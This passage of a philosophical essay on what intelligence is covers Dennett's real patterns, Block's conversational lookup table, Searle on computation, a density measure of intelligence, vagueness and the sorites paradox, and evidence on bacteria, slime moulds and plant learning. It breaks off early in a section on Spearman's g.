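We choose how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter description. With a quarter of the dots flipped, someone who needs an exact copy must send the 811 bits of exceptions. Someone who only wants the general look can stop after 30 bits and accept 250 wrong dots. A third person may care that a quarter of the dots are wrong but not which ones. For such purposes, The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* observes, even randomness compresses very well, because we can model coin tossing just by tossing a coin. So the row with half its dots flipped has a very short description if any row of that kind will do, but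 none shorter than the row itself if we need those exact dots. Each of these people can still be mistaken, for instance about how many dots are wrong.

Dennett's most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell goes off. Some patterns move across the grid, and enough of them could be combined to build a general-purpose computer that plays chess against itself. It would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide at a millimetre per cell. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. Another observer, who realised that it was playing chess, could predict White's next move by working out the best one in her head.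 Her prediction might be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But the chess still meets Dennett's criterion for a real feature of the grid, even though someone who knew the state of every cell could miss it.

### Two good descriptions

Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both profit by betting on what comes next. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise. Suppose Jones's rule takes 30 bits to state and is wrong about a quarter of the dots, while Brown's takes 500 bits and is wrong about a twentieth. An exact copy of 1,000 dots needs the rule plus corrections for its errors, which is 30 + 811 = 841 bits for Jones and 500 + 286 = 786 for Brown. Both totals are less than the 1,000 bits needed to record the dots one by one, so both patterns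 are real.

Brown may say that his description is *more* real. Jones can answer that he places his bets at a glance and is getting just as rich. But if the dots continue in the same way, 10,000 of them will take about 8,100 bits to store by Jones's method and 3,400 by Brown's. It's a fact that Brown's description is better for keeping a long record exactly, though Jones's may be better for betting quickly.

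Dennett thinks that some disagreements could be harder to resolve. Jones and Brown now try to work out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They mostly agree, but sometimes differ about what she'll do, such as whether she'll order the steak or the lobster. Sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can use his failures to improve his theory. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett replies that this comparison understates the disagreement, since Jones and Brown make different predictions.

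This shows that such a stand-off could last, but not that it often does. More evidence usually favours one interpretation, and Dennett accepts that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, as when its defender has to invent ever stranger beliefs to save it. Some popular systems of patterns, such as astrology, also fail his test. He remarks that astrologers have made money by selling their predictions, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. If two biologists predicted an octopus's behaviour equally well while crediting it with different goals, there might be no answer to which goals it really had, but it would still be true that the octopus was far more predictable than a coin toss.

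### A machine with a stored answer for everything

Jones and Brown describe only what Ella does. If two machines would behave alike in all circumstances, any pattern in one's behaviour is also in the other's. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that one could still be intelligent and the other not. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

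Block argues against the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores these conversations. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When she answers, it finds the conversations that start with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Proudfoot's criterion excludes this lookup table because it requires machines to exist in the actual world.

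The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. Anyone who took him for a genius would change her mind on learning this.

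Block's objection must be about how the table holds a conversation. His whole objection can't be that the table borrows its wit from its programmers, because he thinks it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. The table also differs from the chess program that turns out to be useless at anything else, because for an hour it can do everything in conversation that it seemed able to do.

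Not everyone agrees that the table is unintelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that the table does process information, if inefficiently, and that this and its behaviour together might earn it some level of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the table lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. That argument needs a flaw in the table's behaviour, which Block has stipulated to be sensible throughout. A critic could object that the table runs out of replies after an hour, but Block answers that people run out too, when they die. The critic may say that a person *could* have continued, given more time and memory, but this appeals to the person's inner mechanisms and so concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on them.

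### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Suppose the interrogator has 30 symbols, enough for the alphabet, a space and a few punctuation marks, and types 1,000 characters. She could type 30¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages. Since log₁₀ 30 is about 1.477, the table needs about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry on every atom, the table would fill about 10¹³⁹⁷ universes.

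Most of those entries are replies to gibberish, but removing them would still leave too many. If only ten words could sensibly follow each word, a 200-word exchange would have 10²⁰⁰ versions. Other assumptions also give impossibly large numbers. Block discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott of about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes for fifty exchanges.

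Whether this answers Block depends on what his opponent was claiming. If the claim is about what "intelligent" means, an imaginary counterexample is enough. No human being is four metres tall, and perhaps none could be, but we can imagine one who is, so being shorter than that isn't part of what "human" means. Likewise, if we can coherently imagine a table that converses perfectly and has no intelligence, intelligence isn't simply the capacity to converse.

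The claim may instead be that good conversation is reliable evidence of intelligence in the world as it is. Then the table's size is a very good answer to Block, because nothing we meet will converse by that method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that other unintelligent methods might be physically possible. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA, imitating a person who is often bored or inattentive. He also suggests restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. But that vocabulary still allows about 10⁵⁸⁶ sequences of 200 words, so the tricks would have to produce nearly all the replies.

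A scientist might also propose the behavioural definition as a useful tool, without claiming it captures the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Imaginary lookup tables would then be a weaker objection to it. Block grants this in principle, but says nobody had given a reason to expect the definition to be useful.

Dennett responded by amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also found the condition unclear. If the machine must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may fail the test, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, some version of the table may pass. The second half of this dilemma is weak, given the numbers above, but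 the first half holds, and Block is right that the amended definition concedes his point.

### Who decides what a machine computes?

Block's argument works only if there is a fact about whether a machine is looking its answers up or working them out. The philosopher John Searle had already argued in his "Chinese Room" thought experiment that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written replies are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle assumed there that the man, or a computer in his place, is running a certain program. He questions this assumption too in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*

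Hearts pump blood whether or not anyone is watching, but a voltage in a chip is a 0 or a 1 only because engineers decide to treat it as one. Searle argues that if computing only requires that someone could assign symbols to a thing's physical states, then everything computes. The wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

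Searle grants that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. If we call a stone's temperature at noon "two plus three" and its temperature a minute later "five", the stone has added. But to make it add two and four, we have to invent new labels, and we must already know the answer to do so. A calculator keeps the same labels, and if we had pressed other keys, it would have shown a different sum. Millhouse (2021) develops a related criterion for patterns in general: when a physical system instantiates a pattern well, a short program can compute our interpretation of it. For the stone, the program would need a longer list of labels with every new sum.

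Searle thinks his deeper point still holds. Even if events in a brain match the steps of a program, he says, they are a computation only relative to someone who interprets them that way. He compares them to objects in nature that might be shaped like chairs but wouldn't function as chairs until somebody used or regarded them as chairs. He therefore calls the claim that the brain is a digital computer ill defined rather than false.

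Part of how we describe a system can be up to us. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes AND if we read high as 1 and low as 0, but OR if we read them the other way round. Both readings are equally short, and nothing physical in the circuit favours either. Dennett makes a similar point about a device that two people interpret as different computing machines, disagreeing about which of its actions are errors. He thinks there is no answer to the question of which machine it really is.

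Block's distinction between a machine that stores each answer separately and one that reuses its parts doesn't depend on which states we call 0 and which we call 1. If we swap the labels, a lookup table still has a separate physical record for every input, and a device that multiplies by a rule still uses the same few parts over and over. Searle himself allows that such patterns are there to be found. So one can agree with him that "computing" is a description we supply, and still hold that there is a fact about which kind of machine a device is.

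### Counting outputs against size

That difference looks like something one could measure. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes to do so by comparing what a system can produce with how much it takes to describe the system. The formula for "intelligence density" is

*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system *S* can give in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length of its full description, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives no real help in describing the other. This is close to Dennett's idea. A lookup table is the complete list of a machine's behaviour, and an algorithm is a shorter description of it.

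A multiplication table for single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries of about 14 bits each, and its density is only about 0.0001. Choi estimates that the ordinary school method, with its small times table and rules for carrying, takes about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ problems with two *n*-digit numbers, so the method's density is about 6.6*n*/800. That is 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with *n*. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain when its density rises without limit like this.

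| System | Size as the numbers get longer | Density | Choi's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Grows exponentially | Falls towards zero | Memorises |
| Adding circuit, built wider for longer numbers | Grows in proportion | Stays about the same | Computes without knowing |
| Algorithm | Stays fixed | Rises without limit | Knows |

The measure gives Block's table a score of almost zero. If the table holds *N* different replies and each takes about log *N* bits to store, its density is log *N* / (*N* log *N*), which is 1/*N*. With 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, that is 10⁻¹⁴⁷⁷. This result holds whether or not anyone could build the table, so it is a better answer to Block than the objection that the table wouldn't fit in the universe.

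Choi's counting is less consistent than the formula suggests. For a single logic gate, Choi counts the possible outputs, 0 and 1, but for the adding circuit, Choi counts pairs of inputs. There are 2²ⁿ pairs of *n*-bit numbers but fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ different sums. Similarly, the 100 single-digit products include only 37 different numbers. This inconsistency changes the densities by a modest factor and doesn't change the three verdicts.

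A worse problem is that the formula doesn't include correctness. Choi acknowledges this, and regards a system that generalises but gives wrong answers as badly calibrated rather than unintelligent. But a program that merely repeats whatever anyone types would be highly intelligent by the formula. It is tiny, its outputs are as varied as its inputs, and its density rises without limit, faster than that of the multiplication method. Choi accepts that a source of true randomness would also pass, and turns to correctness to deal with such cases. That doesn't exclude the repeating program, which is always correct if the task is to repeat, so somebody still has to decide which tasks should count.

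Choi acknowledges that the density of a brain also depends on whether we describe it by its synapses or its molecules, and that an evaluator has to judge correctness when a task has no exact answers. In practice, people disagree about independence too. A poet, for example, may hear two different thoughts in "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog". Choi replies that an ideal judge, who could always find the shortest description, would settle such cases, and that no reasonable change of units affects whether the density keeps rising.

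The boundary of the system is harder to settle. Choi leaves scratch paper out of the system, since people need it for long calculations and we still say they can multiply. But suppose someone feeds a one-digit adding circuit one column at a time and passes on the carry, so that it can add numbers of any length. If that person is outside the system, the one-digit circuit knows addition, while a wide circuit made from many copies of it does not. Choi says at one point that the system includes whatever drives the repetition, and at another that the loop is external. Whether the one-digit circuit knows addition depends on which statement we follow.

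Choi also responds to both of Searle's arguments. One could ask infinitely many sums in Chinese, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a general method. And relabelling the molecules in a wall gives it no new independent responses to different inputs. Neither point shows that the man or the room understands Chinese, unless understanding is giving correct answers by a general method, which Searle denies. Choi concedes that this offers a competing framework and doesn't refute Searle on his own terms.

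### Specifying the right process

Block says that his table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and wishes he could say more about what richness is. Anyone who makes the right inner process a condition of intelligence has to say more. They must specify how much storage is too much, since people also store answers, such as times tables and chess openings. Choi's criterion gives a clear answer only as problems grow without limit, but every real brain and machine can handle problems only up to some size. They must also specify which parts and helpers belong to the system, and over what range of tasks it has to work things out for itself.

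A condition for intelligence must not require everything intelligent to work as we do. Block imagines Martians whose conversation, films and scientific papers are as good as ours, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent, so his own condition only rules out certain processes.

Yet Block is tempted to rule out more than lookup tables. He describes a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of your psychology, works out what you would do in each situation, and makes the robot do it. Such a robot might be compact and cope with endless new situations, so it could do very well by Choi's measure. Block doubts that it thinks. He suggests that the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states, but that may be true of the Martians as well. Two people who both dismiss the lookup table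 could therefore study the robot's complete wiring diagram, agree on every detail, and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they never said which feature of the process they require.

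## Is there a point at which intelligence begins?

People who agree that intelligence requires some feature, such as the ability to adjust to what happens, still have to agree on how much of it is enough. A thermostat can hardly adjust at all, a person can adjust a great deal, and a bacterium is somewhere in between. The bacterium finds food by comparing the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago. A slime mould, a single cell that can spread wider than a hand, finds short routes between pieces of food. A crow can bend a wire into a hook to lift food out of a tube, and a person can also teach someone else to do it.

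The gaps between these are wide, but we can imagine filling them with machines and creatures that each differ from the last by one detail, such as another second of memory or another chemical they can detect. Number them from 0, the thermostat, to 1,000, the person. Now someone argues:

1. Item 0 is not intelligent.
2. If an item is not intelligent, the next one isn't either, because the difference is too small to matter.
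3. So item 1,000, the person, is not intelligent.

Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version was about how many grains make a heap. The argument also works in reverse, starting with an intelligent person and concluding that a thermostat is intelligent. *Semantic Indecision* (Grinsell, 2017) gives the example of Reno, Nevada, known as "the biggest little city in the world". One new resident never stops a city from being little, so adding residents one at a time leads to the conclusion that New York is little too.

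According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument needs a series ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbours in the series must barely differ, and the word must be true of one end and false of the other. The ordering is the weak point for intelligence, because memory, senses and planning need not improve together, so many different series could lead from a thermostat to a person. But one series is enough to create the paradox, and evolution provides a real one, since each of your ancestors, back to a single-celled organism, had nearly the same abilities as its own parents.

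### Where could the line be?

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think premise 2 is false. They think there is a last item that isn't intelligent and a first one that is, perhaps 411 and 412, but nobody can find out which they are. Williamson thinks the way speakers are disposed to use a word determines its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If 412 is the first intelligent item, someone who calls it intelligent is right only by luck, since she would have said the same of 411. Critics find it hard to believe in a boundary that nobody could discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we couldn't recognise the correct rule for getting from use to boundary unless we already knew where the boundary was.

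On this theory, every item either is intelligent or isn't, but where the line falls depends partly on how English speakers use the word "intelligent". If they had used it slightly more broadly, the line might have fallen at 405, even though items 405 to 411 would have been exactly the same. So even a sharp line need not mark any important change in what the items can do.

*Supervaluationists* think our use of the word doesn't settle where the line falls, so we could acceptably draw it anywhere from, say, item 300 to item 500. On their view, a statement is true if it is true wherever we draw the line within that range, and false if it is false wherever we draw it. The person is therefore intelligent and the thermostat isn't, but "item 350 is intelligent" is neither true nor false. Premise 2 is false, because every acceptable line has an unintelligent item on one side and an intelligent one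 on the other.

A drawback is that "there is a first intelligent item" is true, though it isn't true of any particular item that it is the first. That is like being told that somebody in the room has won the raffle, but that it isn't true of anyone there that they have won. It is also unclear which lines are acceptable. If 300 is, why not 299? "Acceptable" therefore seems to be vague in the same way as "intelligent".

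Others hold that truth itself comes in degrees. Let "item *n* is intelligent" be true to degree *n*/1,000. In a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A, then B" is wholly true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise has the value

1 − (truth of A − truth of B).

When the argument runs downwards from the person, its first step, "If item 1,000 is intelligent, so is item 999", has the value 1 − (1 − 0.999) = 0.999. Every other step is just as close to wholly true, which explains why we are inclined to accept them all, but a thousand losses of 0.001 add up to a fall from 1 to 0.

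It is hard to say what could make item 412 intelligent to degree 0.412 rather than 0.413. The numbers also bring back a sharp line, between the thermostat at exactly 0 and item 1 at 0.001. And they put every case on one scale, although some cases may not be comparable in that way. If two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, neither may be redder than the other. Similarly, neither an octopus nor a crow may be more intelligent than the other.

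| Theory | Is there a first intelligent item? | Is item 350 intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but unknowable boundary | Yes, but nobody can know which | Yes or no, but nobody can know |
| Truth on every acceptable line | Yes, but no particular item is it | Neither true nor false |
| Degrees of truth | No single step goes from wholly false to wholly true | True to degree 0.35 |

The theories disagree about the middle of the series, but under any of them we can say that the person is intelligent and the thermostat isn't. Someone who believes in ground truth can therefore accept any of these theories, unless they also want a discoverable yes or no for every creature.

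### Could consciousness be different?

Something can have a little of a property without being a borderline case of it. A dim lamp, for example, is still definitely on. Simon (2016) argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that consciousness works the same way. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Its experience may be faint or confused, but in Simon's view the creature can't be a borderline case of having any experience at all.

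Simon's argument starts from other vague words. We can explain why a man is a borderline case of "tall" by giving his height, perhaps 5 feet 10, and why a woman is a borderline case of "rich" by giving her income. Simon thinks every borderline case has some description like this, which would let a competent speaker see what makes it borderline. He then appeals to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave and function just as conscious ones do but have no experience. If a description of a creature's brain and behaviour could equally fit a zombie, it can't show that the creature is borderline conscious rather than not conscious at all. He argues that no other description would do better.

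Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, defends the opposite view, that there are borderline cases of consciousness, by ruling out the alternatives that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line. He rejects the sharp line because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. If consciousness switched on suddenly, as water freezes (though even freezing takes time), we would expect many abilities to change at the same moment, but neither animal species nor developing infants show such a jump.

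A defender of the sharp line could say that consciousness starts with a tiny amount, just as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that it is hard to find a creature with so little. A lizard that has any visual experience presumably sees more than one grey dot, and the same goes for ants and snails. To find something simple enough, we have to go down to the thermostat, which the philosopher David Chalmers has taken seriously as a candidate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, the philosopher Michael Tye concluded that even the basic particles of matter have a simple form of consciousness, because he could find no other place for a sharp line.

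Schwitzgebel admits that we can't imagine what it would be like to be a borderline conscious snail, but he thinks it is a mistake to try, because there would not definitely be anything it was like. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would see no borderline cases either. The review of Tye's book compares consciousness with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be on the borderline of being alive, because they thought life required a vital force. We have given up that theory and now accept viruses as borderline. The example shows how a conviction that a property must be all-or-nothing can come from a mistaken theory of it, though it doesn't show that consciousness has borderline cases.

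Whoever is right, Simon's argument doesn't apply to intelligence if intelligence depends only on what something can do. We can describe item 350 in full. It might remember the last ten seconds, detect four chemicals, and get out of some dead ends but not others. A competent speaker can then see exactly what makes it a borderline case. People who think intelligence requires consciously understanding what one is doing can't give this reply, and for them the dispute about consciousness is also about intelligence.

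### What bacteria and slime moulds can do

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, largely random direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted longer when they led towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical. The bacterium therefore drifts towards food without steering. In the same year, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed how such cells detect an improvement. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella* bacteria into a stronger, uniform solution of an attractant. No direction was better than any other, yet the bacteria tumbled less for a while, as they would when swimming towards food. The bacteria must have been comparing the present concentration with the recent past. They record the past through a chemical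 change in their receptors, which lags a few seconds behind the current concentration.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a network of tubes that forms one giant cell. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth spread pieces of it through a small maze and waited until the pieces had merged and filled every passage. They then put food at two points joined by four routes. Within hours, the cell had withdrawn from the dead ends and the longer routes, leaving a thick tube along one of the shortest. It didn't reliably distinguish two passages whose lengths differed by about 2 per cent. Nakagaki and his colleagues wrote that the result implied "a primitive intelligence". But the slime mould already occupied the whole maze when the test began, so it had an easier problem than a rat that has to find its way from the entrance.

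In 2010, Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and others gave the slime mould a harder problem. They put 36 pieces of food on a plate in the positions of cities around Tokyo, placed the slime mould at Tokyo, and let it grow for about a day. Its network and the region's railways were both about 1.8 times as long as the shortest network that could join all the points, and travel between points was about equally direct. The railways were sturdier, since a random break would isolate part of them about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent or more for the slime mould's network.

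Tero's team reproduced such networks with a simple rule in which tubes widen when a lot of fluid flows through them and shrink when little does. Take two equally wide tubes that join the same two points, one 3 cm long and the other 6 cm. The same pressure drives twice as much fluid through the short one. The short tube then widens relative to the long one and takes a larger share of the flow, until the long tube disappears. The cell needs no map, and no part of it compares the routes. Some people will stop calling the slime mould intelligent when they learn this, as people do with machines, even though it still finds short routes.

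### Can plants learn?

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves when something disturbs it. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested whether it would stop folding them if the disturbance proved harmless. This simple kind of learning is called habituation. They dropped 56 potted plants 15 cm onto foam, in seven sessions of 60 drops over one day. The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of the day they no longer closed. Plants grown in dim light, which lose more by folding their leaves, habituated faster.

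The plants might simply have been exhausted. To check, the researchers shook them for five seconds, and the leaves closed. Decades earlier, according to the history of these experiments in *Learning in Plants*, *Mimosa* leaves that had stopped responding to drops of water still closed at the touch of a finger. These results are strong evidence against complete exhaustion, and they show that the plant responds differently to different disturbances. The biologist Robert Biegler objected that the 2014 study had left several standard signs of habituation untested. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, answered that earlier studies had covered some of them and that tired leaves could not have folded completely when shaken.

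The evidence about memory is weaker. When the researchers retested plants six days later, those in dim light kept their leaves as open as before, and some plants did so after 28 days. But they measured the leaves only at the end of each session of 60 drops. They acknowledged that the plants might have quickly habituated again on day six rather than remembered, although they noticed some reopening after only two or three drops.

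Associative learning would be more impressive. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome because it had come before food. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues tried to train pea seedlings to treat a fan as a sign of light (*Learning by Association in Plants*, 2016). Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped tube. For three days, a fan blew before and during an hour of blue light, either from the same arm of the Y as the light or from the opposite one. On the fourth day, the researchers ran only the fan, placed so that a seedling that had learned the association would grow away from where the light had last been. In the two training groups, 62 and 69 per cent did so. All 19 control seedlings, which had no fan that day, grew towards where the light had last been.

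Those percentages represent 8 and 9 seedlings out of 13. If the fan had merely disturbed the plants, so that each grew left or right at random, 17 or more out of 26 would have grown in the "learned" direction about 8 per cent of the time. The result looked much stronger because the controls behaved so uniformly. A second experiment by the same team also found that most seedlings followed the fan, but only when they were trained during the daytime phase of their internal clocks.

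Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and an independent scorer who didn't know which treatment each plant had received. The differences between trained plants and controls were well within what chance would produce, both in a comparison of 61 trained plants with 60 controls (p = 0.335) and in one of 42 with 40 (p = 0.387). But about 40 per cent of the plants had grown too fast or too slowly to be counted, and the controls grew towards the last light only slightly more often than away from it.

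In their *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues raised this as an objection. Pavlov could not have taught dogs that didn't salivate at food, and they suspected that stray light in Markel's smaller, more crowded chamber had confused the plants. Markel replied in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that the lamps inside the tubes gave most of the light in both set-ups. He found it more surprising that the original controls had all responded to a single hour of light, since in seedlings of another species an hour barely starts the stem bending. He didn't claim to have ruled out learning. If light hardly guided his peas, his experiment was a poor test of whether peas can associate a fan with light, but it does cast doubt on the original method. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of older studies,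 mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of their positive results either. For now there is reasonable evidence that *Mimosa* habituates, but no replicated evidence that plants learn by association.

People's opinions about plant intelligence seem to depend little on which behaviour they are judging. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* reports a survey in which people rated examples of plant behaviour, some chosen to show intelligence and others to show mere behaviour. Sixty-four per cent gave the same opinion of every example, and only two respondents told the two kinds apart.

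### What "proto-intelligence" could mean

"Proto-intelligence", a term that might be applied to bacteria, slime moulds and *Mimosa*, has no standard definition. Researchers more often write about "minimal" or "basal" cognition. People who use "proto-intelligence" could mean at least three things.

They may mean a low degree of the same capacity. A slime mould and a crow can both find routes to food, for example, but the crow can cope with many more kinds of obstacle. Or they may mean that something has some components of intelligence but not others. *Mimosa* can learn to ignore a harmless fall but, as far as anyone knows, can't plan. Or they may mean a precursor from which fuller intelligence later developed, as a baby's babbling comes before speech.

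An ancestor of intelligent animals can be more capable than a species alive today. The last common ancestor of crows and people, which lived over 300 million years ago, had a brain and could probably learn far more than a slime mould can. Today's slime moulds aren't ancestors of crows or people. They have been evolving for as long as we have and are well adapted to the way they live.

The prefix "proto-" can wrongly suggest that "proto-intelligence" is an early attempt at human intelligence, as a prototype car is an early attempt at the car later sold, and that other creatures rank below us. Rosciglione (2026) recalls in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* that even Charles Darwin compared the tip of a root to the brain of a "lower animal". The numbered series from thermostat to person invites the same mistake. It puts the slime mould below the crow because we chose steps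 that lead up to a person. A series that led up to the best possible network-builder without a nervous system would leave the crow out.

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett recommends saying that simple systems "sorta" understand or "sorta" want things. A chess program sorta knows that its queen is in danger, using subroutines that sorta know much less, down to parts so simple that they only switch between 0 and 1. He argues that understanding can be built out of parts that don't fully understand. Otherwise we would have to find a part of the brain that understands everything by itself, and then explain how that part does it.

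Dennett also discusses the philosopher David Sanford's argument that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. Dennett advises us not to look for the first mammal. There was a long period of "sorta" mammals, which doesn't make a cow any less of a mammal. But "sorta" could mean that a system has a little of the whole capacity or that it has only some of its parts, so anyone who calls *Mimosa* sorta intelligent still has to explain which they mean.

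The biologist Michael Levin goes further than Dennett in looking for goals outside brains. In 2012, he and his colleagues Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams disturbed the development of tadpoles so that their eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. As the animals grew, the organs in many of them moved along unusual paths to roughly their normal positions. Levin treats this as tissue reaching a goal by a new route. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he places systems on a continuum according to what it takes to change their behaviour. We have to alter the mechanism of a clock, but we can reset a thermostat, train a dog with rewards, and give a person reasons. He also compares systems by how far their goals reach. A bacterium's goals concern its immediate surroundings over a few seconds or minutes, while a person may work for something that will happen after her death.

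Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, apply Levin's continuum to AI systems and value it as a method. They would rather map what a system can do than argue about whether it is intelligent, a question they consider too imprecise to be a starting point. This avoids the sorites paradox, because nobody has to draw a line. But calling the tissue's behaviour "goal-directed" still requires a standard. Levin thinks we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict and control it, much as Dennett does in his account of the intentional stance, and people can disagree about how much help is enough.

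### Does everything become intelligent?

A critic may say that if intelligence has no starting point, everything has some intelligence. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whenever we push it away. If a thermostat has a little intelligence because it keeps returning a room to 20 °C, the marble seems to have a little too, and calling something intelligent is no longer informative.

But a graded property can be completely absent. People own different amounts of money, and a stone owns none. Whether intelligence is like money or like mass, which every stone has, depends on how we specify it. The psychologist William James suggested a test in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if we put a card in between, they just press against it. Romeo, kept from Juliet by a wall, looks for another way to reach her. If intelligence requires finding another way when the usual one fails, the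 filings have none, and neither does the marble, which stays where it is if we block its path. An ordinary thermostat has none either, because when someone leaves a window open, it just keeps the heating on. The slime mould has some, since it can send out new tubes when we cut an old one.

Rosciglione proposes a stricter standard for cognition in plants. An organism must combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly among responses, use information that outlasts the stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response description can't capture. She argues that not everything that keeps itself alive is cognitive, and calls her criteria operational thresholds. The thermostat fails all of them. A bacterium combines several chemical signals and keeps a few seconds' record of them, but it is debatable whether running for longer or shorter is a flexible choice.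 So the reply to the critic works, but only for someone who has said what the capacity is. Anyone who counts any return to a steady state as intelligence has to include the marble.

Some things clearly have none of the capacity, but we still need a purpose to decide where to draw a line among things that have some of it. A zookeeper deciding which animals get puzzles to keep them occupied needs a yes or no for each species, and no theory of vagueness will provide one. She can choose tool use as her threshold, and whether a species uses tools is a matter of fact. But the threshold may not suit her purpose. If she gives puzzles to the crows but not to the parrots, because she has never seen the parrots use a tool, the parrots may get bored and pull out their own feathers.

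## Is human intelligence one ability or several?

Most adults are well past any plausible threshold for intelligence, so we can compare two of them without deciding where intelligence begins. But if one has a larger vocabulary and the other is better at reading maps, the comparison depends on whether these are separate abilities or two signs of the same one. Psychologists have a lot of evidence about this because they have given people batteries of mental tests for over a century.

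In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in other, seemingly unrelated subjects. Later researchers found the same pattern, now called the *positive manifold*, in almost every battery of mental tests. People with large vocabularies are, on average, somewhat better than others at arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes and at repeating lists of digits. Spearman proposed that this happens because all these tasks draw on one general ability, which he called *g*.

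### How to extract g from a set of tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they show no tendency to. Suppose a large group of people take four tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

Statisticians describe how much scores differ from person to person by their variance. If we rescale each test to have a variance of 1, the four tests have 4 units between them. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. These four tests are alike, so each gets a weight of ½, and the variance of the sum is

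(½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

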